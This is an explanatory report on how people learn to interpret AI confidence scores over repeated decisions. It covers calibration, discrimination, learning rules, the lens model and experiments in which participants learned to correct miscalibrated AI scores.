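# How people learn to use AI confidence scores over repeated decisions

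## What there is to learn about a confidence score

A confidence score is a number that an AI system displays with an answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. A program that analyzes photographs of skin may show "malignant, 87%", and a chatbot may say, if the user asks, that it is 90% sure. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, computes a probability for each category, and the score is typically the largest of them (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). People often can't access such probabilities in commercial chatbots, so they ask the model to state a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models this way.

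Confidence scores exist because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which answers to doubt. Someone who uses the same system repeatedly can learn how likely the AI is to be right at each score, and how to use that estimate to decide whether to take the AI's answer or keep their own. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, describe the mapping from scores to accuracy as an internal map that people adjust after prediction errors. The user's estimate at a given score is the AI's *perceived accuracy*. Acting on the AI's answer is *reliance*, which is different from reporting trust in a questionnaire.

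### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Guo and colleagues give the standard illustration, in which 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Formally, for every value of p, an answer with a score of p has probability p of being right. An AI shows *overconfidence* when its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy and *underconfidence* when it is lower.

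The following invented figures describe two AIs that each answer 200 questions.

| AI | Score shown | Answers | Right answers | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| A | 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| B | 99% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| B | 90% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Both AIs get 150 answers right, an accuracy of 75%. But A is calibrated, so the answers it marks "90%" are right 90% of the time, while B is overconfident, and only 60% of the answers it marks "90%" are right.

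A and B are equal in *discrimination*, the degree to which a score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its calibration. Each sorts its answers into a better pile and a worse pile, and A's piles are as accurate as B's. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one, and it is 0.70 for both A and B. So a user who has learned that B's answers are right 90% of the time when the score is 99%, and 60% of the time when it is 90%, knows as much about each answer's chance of being right as a user of A.

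If an AI got 75% of its 200 answers right and showed 75% beside every one, its score would be perfectly calibrated, but the user couldn't use it to tell which answers were more likely to be right. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that always outputs the base rate. Users can learn to correct for poor calibration if the errors are consistent, but learning can't supply discrimination that the score lacks.

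Current systems can be poorly calibrated and still give higher scores to the problems they are more likely to solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry and estimate its chance of settling each one before it began work. On the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, the average estimate was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine (10.3%). The estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71. The model settled 3 of the 8 conjectures it had rated between 80% and 89%, and 2 of the 42 it had rated below 60%. These numbers are small, but a mathematician could still use the estimates to decide where to begin.

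Two systems can also differ the way A and B do. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each answered 97.1% of questions on a chart-reading quiz correctly, but their average stated confidence was 89 and 98, respectively. On harder questions about a set of financial documents, answers given with a confidence of 90 or above were right about 95% of the time for Fable 5 and about 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These last two figures are rough because the grading software marked some correct answers as wrong. Even so, someone who switches from one system to the other has reason to relearn the scale.

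The same confidence score from one system may mean different things on different types of question. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on puzzles about physical space and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions whose answers it could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question tested. A user who applied a single correction to every score would do fairly well with Claude but would be misled with Gemini.

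The usual summary of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One groups the answers into bands by score, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

For A the result is zero. For B it is ½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.195, so the score is off by 19.5 percentage points on average. Khaitan and colleagues report an ECE of 0.513 for the conjectures. Because the formula discards the sign of each gap, an underconfident system could also have an ECE of 0.195. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) notes this shortcoming. ECE also depends on how one draws the bands.

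Li and Steyvers (2026) apply the same formula to people by replacing the AI's stated confidence with perceived accuracy, which they define as the share of trials on which participants judged the AI to be right. However, a participant who knows that the AI is right 90% of the time at a certain score, and therefore sensibly judges it right every time that score appears, still registers an error of 10 points.

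### When to follow the AI

Suppose a task has two possible answers. Let a be the AI's chance of being right on a given kind of case, h the user's chance, and b the chance that both are right. The AI alone is right with probability a − b, and the user alone is right with probability h − b. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the user should follow the AI if a is greater than h.

When the user and the AI disagree, the overlap in their mistakes doesn't affect whom the user should follow, only how strongly the odds favour that choice. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the user 60%, and their errors are independent, then both are right 48% of the time (b = 0.48), and the AI is right in 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%, of their disagreements. The rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A doctor who considers a missed tumour far worse than a needless biopsy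 would have to shift the threshold.

Learning the mapping matters because the a in this rule is the AI's real chance of being right, which may differ considerably from the displayed number. A user who is right on 70% of the questions in the table, regardless of the AI's score, should follow A's answers marked 90% and overrule those marked 60%. The user will then be right on 90 + 70 = 160 of the 200 questions, compared with 150 for the AI alone and 140 for the user alone. A newcomer who takes B's numbers literally sees only scores above 70%, follows all of them and gets 150 right. Learning how often B's 90% answers are right raises the total to 160.

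*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) defines the switch-point as the score at which the AI is as likely to be right as the user. For this user it lies between 60% and 90% with A, and between 90% and 99% with B. The paper's mathematical model assumes a user who already knows the mapping, so it gives an upper limit on what people can achieve. Li and Steyvers also ran an experiment in which 110 people judged which of four colours was most common in a moving field of dots, saw an AI's answer with a score from 0 to 100, and could then revise their own. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time but differed in discrimination. At AUCs of 0.50, 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99, participants' final accuracy was 67%, 69%, 73% and 78% respectively, up from about 55% before they saw the advice. A fifth AI, right only 55% of the time but with an AUC of 0.99, also brought its users to 78%. Each group had only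 21 to 23 people. Participants learned the correct answer after each of the 100 trials, so these results include the effect of anything they found out about the scores during the experiment.

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimates h, the person's chance of being right, from that person's answers to similar cases and compares it directly with a, the AI's calibrated confidence. It concentrates on the cases where only one of the two is right. Most users have no such estimate and have to judge h for themselves.

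### Measuring how well people tell good answers from bad

Final accuracy depends on how well the user judges the AI's answers and on how good the user and the AI each are at the task. To measure the user's judgment separately, researchers use two rates from signal detection theory, which studies how people tell a signal from noise. The *hit rate* is the share of the AI's right answers that the user accepts, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of its wrong answers that the user accepts. A user who accepts only the answers A gives with 90% confidence accepts 90 of its 150 right answers, a hit rate of 0.60, and 10 of its 50 wrong ones, a false alarm rate of 0.20.

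Either rate can be pushed up merely by accepting more of everything. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", corrects for this:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes roughly 1. A person who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero. The user of A just described has a d′ of about 1.1, and so does a user of B who has learned to accept only the 99% answers. The newcomer who accepts everything from B has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 1, and so shows no sensitivity.

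Some studies count only the cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI, because advice can change the decision only in those cases. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos. In some of the datasets, the AI gave an answer without a confidence score. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 20% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right. Putting these averages into the formula gives a d′ of only about 0.4.

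The same people were also too reluctant to follow the AI. In about 21 of every 100 decisions, the AI disagreed with them and was right, and in about 13 it disagreed and was wrong. By the averages just given, people ended up right in 17 or 18 of those 34 cases. They would have been right in 21 if they had always followed the AI.

### What happens when people take the score at face value

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), shows the harm a misleading score can do. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence level, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 puzzles; people in a pilot study had solved about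 26% unaided. Confidence appeared as the Italian words for "high", "medium" or "low", not as a number.

On eight puzzles the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, so its confidence fitted the answer. On seven it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, and on the remaining five it showed medium confidence. Between the first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the confidence fitted (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on those where it did not, with an interval that reaches down to zero. On the misfitting puzzles, participants whose first answer was wrong rejected correct advice far more often than they took it.

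This sorting of single answers is closer to discrimination than to calibration as defined above, since one answer cannot be right 80% of the time. The gap between 20 and 2 would also appear if people simply followed "high" and ignored "low". They would gain from every high-confidence right answer in the first group, but in the second they would be misled by the high-confidence wrong answers and ignore the low-confidence right ones. Each participant saw both groups, which contained different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

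Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed the misfit, because they rated the AI's help as slightly more useful on the fitting puzzles (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The difference is small, and participants had little to learn. "High" and "low" agreed with the truth on 8 of the 15 puzzles, which is close to chance, so reinterpreting the words would not have helped much. Li and Steyvers (2026) found, however, that people can learn to correct for an AI that errs in a steady direction.

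### What the user gets to see

Whether such learning happens depends a good deal on what people find out after deciding. With *outcome feedback*, they learn the right answer after each decision. With *summary feedback*, they learn how accurate the AI was over many decisions, either overall or for each confidence level. Without any feedback, they can only compare the AI's answers with their own opinions. With *censored feedback*, they see the outcomes of only some of their choices. For example, a bank that turns down a loan on the AI's advice never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

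## How people learn what an uncertain cue is worth

Psychologists were studying how people learn the worth of unreliable signals decades before AI systems displayed confidence scores, in a field called *multiple-cue probability learning*. A participant sees one or more *cues*, pieces of information that often but not always go with a certain outcome, as a symptom does with a disease. The participant predicts the outcome, in most studies finds out what it was, and moves on to the next case. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications. A confidence score is also a cue, since a high score usually goes with a right answer and the user has to learn how often.

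### The weather prediction task

In the best-known experiment, participants use tarot cards to forecast the weather in an imaginary city. On each trial, they see one, two or three of the four cards, guess rain or sunshine, and then see the weather. Two cards are strong cues, one going with rain and the other with sunshine 75% of the time. The other two are weak and each favour one kind of weather by only 57% to 43%.

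Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex (2022), in *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, gave 22 young adults in Switzerland a version with cartoon sea animals, which "prefer to play" in the snow or in the sun. Over 100 trials the animals appeared equally often:

| Animal | Trials with snow | Trials with sun |
|---|---|---|
| Strong snow cue | 40 | 10 |
| Weak snow cue | 30 | 20 |
| Weak sun cue | 20 | 30 |
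| Strong sun cue | 10 | 40 |

The researchers did not tell participants what each animal indicated. They counted a choice as correct if it was the likelier outcome for that combination of animals, regardless of what the screen then showed. On seven trials neither outcome was likelier, which left 93 to score. A participant who chose perfectly would still have seen the less likely outcome on 13 of those 93, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a choice was good.

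Participants averaged 69 correct choices out of 93, where guessing would give about 46, and 20 of the 22 did better than chance. Those 20 were right 88% of the time when a strong and a weak animal agreed, 83% with a strong animal alone and 69% with a weak animal alone. When both strong animals appeared with one weak one, they were right 54% of the time, close to chance. The two strong animals cancel out, so the best choice depends on the weak one. The participants seem to have looked first at the strong animals instead of adding up all the evidence, although only 8 of the 100 trials tested this.

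Holzworth summarizes two 1965 experiments by Peterson, Hammond and Summers on how people learn to weight cues. In one, 57 people used three cues to predict a number over 200 trials. Their weights for the cues were about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, while the best possible weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. They reliably told the three cues apart after 40 trials, but because their weights were too even, their predictions correlated 0.73 with the outcomes when 0.83 was possible. In the other experiment, 29 nurses ranked three cues correctly within 20 trials. Halfway through, the researchers swapped the best cue with the useless one, and the nurses didn't get the order right again until the third block of 20 trials.

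### The lens model

Much of this research uses a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, the *lens model*. The cues stand in the middle, like a lens. On one side are the true relations between the cues and the outcome, and on the other the relations between the cues and the person's judgement. A person judges well to the extent that the two sides match. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that researchers have used since 1964:

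r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a, *achievement*, is the correlation between the person's judgements and the actual outcomes.
- R_e, *environmental predictability*, is the correlation between the outcomes and the best prediction that a weighted sum of the cues can give.
- R_s, *consistency*, is the correlation between the person's judgements and the weighted sum of the cues that best reproduces those judgements.
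- G, *matching*, is the correlation between the two weighted sums, the one that best predicts the outcome and the one that best describes the person.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is often close to zero, and then achievement is simply G × R_e × R_s.

Suppose a doctor estimates the risk that a skin lesion is malignant from two cues, the AI's stated probability and the doctor's own impression of the photograph. If the cues together allow a correlation of at most 0.80 with the truth, the doctor's weights match at 0.95 (G) and consistency is 0.90 (R_s), then achievement is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.68. Better knowledge of the AI's score would raise G and more consistent judgments would raise R_s, but neither could raise achievement above the 0.80 that the cues allow.

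The equation reflects discrimination but not calibration, because shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change a correlation. In the invented table, the score's correlation with whether the answer is right is about 0.35 for both AI A and AI B. Overestimating every answer's chance of being right by 20 points doesn't lower a user's r_a.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected these statistics for 259 tasks from 78 publications, covering almost 320,000 judgements. Achievement averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, predictability 0.79 and consistency 0.80. A formula that applied each person's own weights with perfect consistency would have achieved about 0.64, so part of people's error comes from applying what they know inconsistently.

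### Two learning rules

The lens model describes what someone has learned by the end of a task. Describing how that learning changes from one trial to the next requires a learning rule. Two simple rules recur in research on automation. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) fitted both to people's estimates of how often an automated aid is right.

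The *delta rule* moves an estimate by a fixed fraction of the last prediction error:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

After each answer, a delta-rule learner moves their estimate of the AI's accuracy toward the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The *learning rate*, α, is the fraction of the gap they close, between 0 and 1. Suppose a user believes that AI B's "90%" answers are right 90% of the time, when only 60% are. With α at 0.4, one wrong answer lowers the estimate from 0.90 to 0.90 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.90) = 0.54, and a right answer then raises it to 0.72. With α at 0.03, the same two answers move it only to 0.873 and then 0.877. Recent outcomes have the most weight, and the last three make up 78% of the estimate when α is 0.4 and 9% when it is 0.03.

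The *Beta-Bernoulli rule* amounts to counting. Its name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that describes a belief about an unknown proportion, and from Bernoulli trials, events that either happen or don't. The user begins as if they had already seen p right answers and q wrong ones, and adds each new answer to the tally:

estimate = (p + right answers seen) ÷ (p + q + all answers seen)

With p = 9 and q = 1, the estimate starts at 0.90. After ten answers, six of them right, it is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. With p = 90 and q = 10, it also starts at 0.90, but the same ten answers lower it only to 96 ÷ 110 = 0.87. So p and q express both what the user expects and how firmly they expect it. One can also read the counting rule as a delta rule whose learning rate shrinks with experience. With p = 9 and q = 1, the rate falls from 1/11 at the first answer to 1/110 at the hundredth.

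The table gives the average estimate, under each rule, for answers that carry a score of 90% and are right 60% of the time.

| Answers seen at this score | Delta rule, α = 0.03 | Delta rule, α = 0.4 | Counting, p = 9, q = 1 | Counting, p = 90, q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 75% | 87% |
| 50 | 67% | 60% | 65% | 80% |
| 100 | 61% | 60% | 63% | 75% |

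The fast delta rule looks best here only because the table shows averages. At α = 0.4, an individual's estimate keeps fluctuating around 60% with a standard deviation of about 24 points, compared with 6 points at α = 0.03. An estimate based on counting gets steadier with every answer, which is ideal if the AI never changes. If the AI does change, the estimate lags because old answers get as much weight as new ones.

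Strickland and colleagues used data from three experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated aid that gave a recommendation but no confidence score. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and moved a slider to show how likely it was to be right next time. For most groups, the aid's accuracy changed without warning. A two-speed delta rule fit the data from 240 students best, ranking first in seven of the eight groups and second in the other. This rule keeps a slow and a fast estimate side by side and uses the fast one when the two differ by enough. Average learning rates ranged across groups from 0.01 to 0.04 for the slow estimate and from 0.11 to 0.44 for the fast one.

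Counting described the students' estimates poorly, even in the group whose aid was 75% accurate throughout, where it would have been the sensible method. The students reacted too strongly to the latest result, perhaps partly because they gave each estimate on the screen that showed whether the aid had just been right. They also differed a good deal. Among those whose data clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fitted best for 7% to 47%, depending on the group.

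### How much people learn from outcomes

Early researchers thought people learned poorly from outcome feedback. Smedslund, who ran one of the first experiments in 1955, called the learning "very slow and peculiarly ineffective", as Rolison (2009) recounts in *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement*. Rolison also describes an explanation that the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer developed in the 1970s. In Brehmer's account, people treat the task as a search for a rule. They try one hypothesis after another, drop a good one when a single outcome contradicts it, and sometimes return to one they have already rejected. Telling participants that the outcomes contained random noise didn't help them. A user who stops believing an AI's 90% scores after one confident mistake makes the same error, since one in ten such answers should be wrong.

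The pooled data are somewhat more encouraging. In the 163 learning tasks for which Karelaia and Hogarth had figures from both the beginning and the end, achievement rose by an average of 0.18, from 0.41, over about 100 trials. But they found no evidence that outcome feedback itself was responsible. The product of matching and consistency rose by 0.17 with outcome feedback, by 0.28 with no feedback, and by 0.35 when participants received *task information*, such as the true weights of the cues. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for differences in the groups' starting levels and tasks, only task information made a reliable difference. The *Psychological Bulletin* version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and reaches the same conclusion.

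This evidence against outcome feedback is limited because only ten of the tasks in the comparison gave no feedback, and the comparison was across studies, not between randomly assigned groups. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also argues that earlier pooled analyses did not correct properly for measurement error and similar flaws, which may have distorted their explanations of why studies differ. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier work in which outcome feedback helped in simple tasks with two cues but failed in complex ones. Someone who weighs an AI's score against their own opinion is closer to the simple case. For them, the equivalent of task information would be summary feedback for each score.

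### Cues that point the wrong way

People learn a cue much more easily if a higher value of the cue means a higher value of the outcome. Björkman found this in 1965 with twelve-year-olds who learned to match the lengths of lines, and Rolison lists a series of later studies that agree. The pattern fits Brehmer's account, in which people try a rising straight line first, then a falling one, then curves. People also say that rising relations are more common in the world. Noisier outcomes make falling relations harder to learn but don't affect rising ones, which suggests that part of the difficulty is giving up the first guess of a rising line.

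In eight experiments, Rolison had people judge job applicants from four personality tests or, in one experiment, house prices from four features. Participants had 80 trials with noisy feedback, usually followed by 40 without feedback. People with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information in the mind, were better at learning falling relations, in which a higher cue value predicts a lower outcome, but not rising ones. Rolison concludes that learning a falling relation takes deliberate effort, while a rising one can be learned with little.

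Instruction removes much of the difficulty of learning a falling rule, in which a higher cue value predicts a lower outcome. According to *Learning of Negative Cue Validities as a Function of Statistical Sophistication*, people could apply such a rule immediately after a thorough explanation. An AI that displays *uncertainty* also presents a falling cue, since a higher number means a less reliable answer, but people can learn this from the label.

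### Kind and wicked learning environments

Practice helps only if people can learn the right lesson from the feedback. Robin Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer call a learning environment *kind* when the information people learn from closely matches the situations where they will use what they learn, and *wicked* when it does not. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They write that accurate, timely feedback and visible, useful task features help people learn, while noisy or late feedback and missing or opaque features make learning harder.

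The laboratory tasks above are kind in most of these respects. Participants see the outcome at once, whatever they chose, and the test cases come from the same source as the practice cases. The tasks are less kind in that the outcomes are noisy. A radiologist who uses an AI in a hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result, never hear about the patients who went home, and find that a software update has changed what a score means. A person using the same learning rule in both settings could end up well informed in the laboratory and misinformed in the hospital.

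Many experiments on AI advice have given participants even less to learn from than the hospital did. Berger, Burton and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI, and only 10 included conditions with outcome feedback. The typical study had 30 trials and no practice. Only three of the ten looked at how people's use of the AI changed over the trials. Across studies, the performance of person and AI together, relative to whichever was better alone, was about a third of a standard deviation higher with outcome feedback. However, the 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69, and none of the studies had varied feedback experimentally. In three studies with trial-level data, participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI only when the task gave them informative signals.

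### A cue that arrives with a label

A confidence score has a stated meaning from the start, unlike a cartoon fish, whose meaning participants have to discover. Higher scores mean greater reliability, and a score of 90% also specifies how reliable the AI should be. In the learning rules, the user's estimate therefore starts at 0.90 instead of 0.50. The user has nothing left to learn about the score if the AI is calibrated, but has to lower that estimate if the AI is overconfident. How long this takes depends on the strength of the initial belief, as the two counting columns in the table above show.

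People seem to give claims about an aid's accuracy some weight without fully believing them. In the third ship experiment, the students read beforehand that the aid had been right 90% of the time, a claim about the aid as a whole rather than a single answer. The starting estimates that Strickland and colleagues fitted for them averaged between 77% and 84%, depending on the group, compared with 58% to 78% in the experiments without such a statement.

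Expectations about a cue's direction may be harder to change than expectations about its strength. Trainees who predicted job performance from personality tests learned the useful tests better when these related to performance in the way occupational stereotypes suggested. Nearly everyone reasonably expects a higher confidence score to mean that the AI is more likely to be right. When Li and Steyvers (2026) reversed the score, many participants struggled with it.

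The other cue is the user's own reading of the case, which fits the laboratory scheme less well. Karelaia and Hogarth distinguish cues that the experimenter gives people from cues that people have to work out for themselves. An AI's score is given, while a doctor has to work out an impression of a photograph and can get better at this with practice. The doctor therefore learns about both skin lesions and the AI from outcome feedback, and the right weight for the AI's score can change while the AI stays the same.

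Each trial also gives less information than in many of the classic tasks, where the feedback was a number. A user who learns only whether an answer was right or wrong needs many answers to average out chance. For the standard error to be half the gap between two accuracy levels, a user needs about 11 answers to tell 60% from 90%, but 64 to tell 80% from 90%. All of these answers must have the same confidence score. If an AI spreads its answers evenly over ten scores, getting 64 at each score takes 640 cases, so no experiment with 50 or 100 trials could show people learning the scores one by one.

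People can learn what a range of confidence scores is worth without learning each score separately. In a 1963 experiment by Carroll, participants learned which position on one line went with a mark at a given position on another. They practised with 15 of 26 marks and filled in the other 11 by following a smooth curve through the ones they knew. Even participants who had practised with randomly paired positions answered as if a smooth relation held. If users treat a confidence scale the same way, a wrong answer at 90% will also lower their expectations for answers at 85% and 95%, and a few dozen trials can be enough to correct them across the whole scale.

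## Learning to correct a miscalibrated AI in 50 trials

Li and Steyvers (2026) tested how much a user can learn about a confidence score in 50 trials. On each trial, their 200 participants saw an AI's score, predicted whether the AI's answer was right, and found out immediately. The AI was right half the time. Participants had no way to work out the answer themselves, so they could beat chance only by using the score. Ordinary use of an AI involves much more than this, but the simple design means any improvement must come from learning about the score.

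The experiment had four versions of the AI:

- The *standard* AI's scores were neither too high nor too low on the whole.
- The *overconfident* AI's scores overstated how often it was right.
- The *underconfident* AI's scores understated it.
- The *reversed* AI gave its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones.

Participants' predictions became significantly more accurate in all four conditions. They also got better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and their estimates of its accuracy at each score moved closer to its real accuracy. The reversed score was by far the hardest, with 44% of participants failing to learn what it meant, compared with under 15% in the other conditions.

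### Two numbers that translate a score

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a *linear-in-log-odds model*, which uses two numbers to turn the score on the screen into a perceived accuracy. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

L(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A score of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.85, 90% becomes 2.20 and 99% becomes 4.60. Scores below 50% give the same values with a minus sign, so 30% becomes −0.85. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so one can shift or stretch it freely and still get a valid probability on converting back. The model is a straight line on this scale:

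L(perceived accuracy) = b + w × L(score)

Someone who takes every score at face value has an intercept (b) of 0 and a slope (w) of 1. The intercept, which Li and Steyvers call baseline trust, raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every score, so it can correct for an AI that is always too sure or always too cautious. The slope, which they call confidence sensitivity, determines how much perceived accuracy changes with the score. With a slope below 1, the user sees less difference between a 60% and a 90% answer than the scores indicate, and with a slope of 0 the user ignores the score. With a negative slope, the user takes a higher score as a sign of lower accuracy.

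The invented AI B from the table of calibration examples is right 90% of the time when it reports 99% confidence and 60% of the time when it reports 90%. A user can correct its scores with two numbers, a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of −1.24.

Psychologists had already used such lines to describe how people distort probabilities in general. *Probabilistic Inference* gives a version by Zhang and Maloney that replaces the intercept with a crossover point, the probability that a person leaves unchanged. On the first trial, Li and Steyvers's participants had an average intercept of about 0.6 and an average slope between 0.45 and 0.65, which puts the crossover near 79%. They expected the AI to be right more often than its score indicated when the score was below that point, and less often when it was above. At a score of 50%, they thought the AI had roughly a 65% chance of being right.

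### One wrong answer, step by step

After each outcome, both numbers change by a delta rule, here the one that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 for animal conditioning. In its usual form, the prediction error drives both changes, and the change in the slope is also proportional to the score in log odds:

error = outcome − perceived accuracy

new b = b + α_b × error

new w = w + α_w × error × L(score)

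Suppose a user has an intercept of 0.60 and a slope of 0.69, close to where participants began. The AI shows 70% confidence and is wrong. The learning rates are 0.46 for the intercept and 0.05 for the slope, the averages Li and Steyvers estimated for wrong answers from the overconfident AI.

1. In log odds, the score is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.847.
2. Before the outcome, the user's perceived accuracy in log odds is 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.847 = 1.185, or about 77%.
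3. The error is 0 − 0.766 = −0.766.
4. The new intercept is 0.60 + 0.46 × (−0.766) = 0.248.
5. The new slope is 0.69 + 0.05 × (−0.766) × 0.847 = 0.658.
6. The new perceived accuracy at 70% is 0.248 + 0.658 × 0.847 = 0.805 in log odds, or about 69%.

The single mistake also lowers the user's expectations at scores that were not on the screen, because the intercept applies to all of them.

| Score | Perceived accuracy before | After one wrong answer at 70% |
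|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 56% |
| 70% | 77% | 69% |
| 90% | 89% | 84% |

If the answer had been right, perceived accuracy at 70% confidence would have risen only from 77% to 79%, based on the rates for right answers from the same AI (0.29 and 0.55). The user already expected a right answer, so the error would have been small.

One could also model this learning as a purely local process. *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, by Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues, describes a network in which each cue value has its own connections to the possible responses, and feedback changes the connections of that value and of similar ones. A mistake at 70% would then change what the user expects at 65% and 75% but have little effect at 99%. The two accounts differ most over scores that a user has rarely seen. Busemeyer and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments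 that people can extend a learned relation beyond the range they practised on, giving answers that go in the right direction but are less accurate than those for new values inside the range. This favours a model with some overall shape, such as a line, but also suggests that someone who has mostly seen scores between 50% and 80% will interpret a 98% less accurately.

### Where participants ended up

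By the 50th trial, the average slope had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 for the standard, overconfident and underconfident AIs, and the intercepts had moved in the direction that would correct each AI's bias. The table converts these averages into perceived accuracy at four confidence scores, using 0.55 for the starting slope and 2.8 for the final slope where Li and Steyvers give a range.

| AI | Intercept | Slope | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
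|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, first trial | 0.6 | 0.55 | 53% | 65% | 74% | 86% |
| Standard, last trial | 0.27 | 2.8 | 11% | 57% | 93% | over 99% |
| Overconfident, last trial | −1.9 | 2.8 | 1% | 13% | 62% | 99% |
| Underconfident, last trial | 2.5 | 2.8 | 53% | 92% | 99% | over 99% |
| Reversed, last trial | 0.45 | −1.2 | 81% | 61% | 36% | 10% |

Participants came to treat a score of 70% as about a 62% chance of being right from the overconfident AI and a 99% chance from the underconfident one. They gave an answer an even chance of being right when the score was about 66% from the overconfident AI or about 29% from the underconfident one.

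The steep slopes are more surprising. Users of a calibrated AI should end up with a slope of 1, but participants who had the standard AI ended near 2.8 and treated its 70% answers as almost certainly right. This was justified because the AI's scores were much more informative than they looked.

### How good the "standard" score really was

Li and Steyvers drew the scores for right answers from one bell curve on the log-odds scale and the scores for wrong answers from another. The curves' means were 2 apart, and each had a standard deviation of 0.5. One can calculate from these figures how likely the AI was to be right at any score.

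Let x be the score in log odds, let m_r and m_w be the averages for right and wrong answers, and let s be the standard deviation. Since the AI was right half the time, the odds that an answer is right equal the height of the first curve at x divided by the height of the second. The logarithm of that ratio is

[(x − m_w)² − (x − m_r)²] ÷ 2s² = (m_r − m_w) ÷ s² × (x − midpoint)

where the midpoint lies halfway between the two averages. The x² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line, and so the linear-in-log-odds model has exactly the right form for this task. The line's slope is 2 ÷ 0.5² = 8. This is the true slope before any rounding of the scores.

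The standard AI was right half the time, so its score curves for right and wrong answers probably lay equally far from 50%. If they did, its scores were around 73% for right answers and 27% for wrong ones, and it was right 96% of the time at a score of 60%. At 70%, the true log odds were 8 × 0.847 = 6.8, so it was right 99.9% of the time.

The standard AI was not calibrated. Its average score matched its average accuracy, but its individual scores were far too close to the middle, with an expected calibration error of about 25 percentage points. Participants who had this AI therefore had as much to learn about the slope as everyone else. Because no group saw calibrated scores, the experiment can't show whether people who start with such scores take them at face value or wrongly adjust them after a few unlucky outcomes.

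The learned slopes of 2.7 to 2.9 were about a third of the true one. This shortfall has a limited effect on perceived accuracy because most scores lay well away from the midpoint. At 73%, a typical score for a right answer from the standard AI, an intercept of 0.27 and a slope of 2.8 give a perceived accuracy of 96%. A right answer then produces an error of only 0.04, so a delta rule makes almost no further adjustment. The fitted slope also depends on how people turn a belief into a yes-or-no prediction, so it may understate what they knew.

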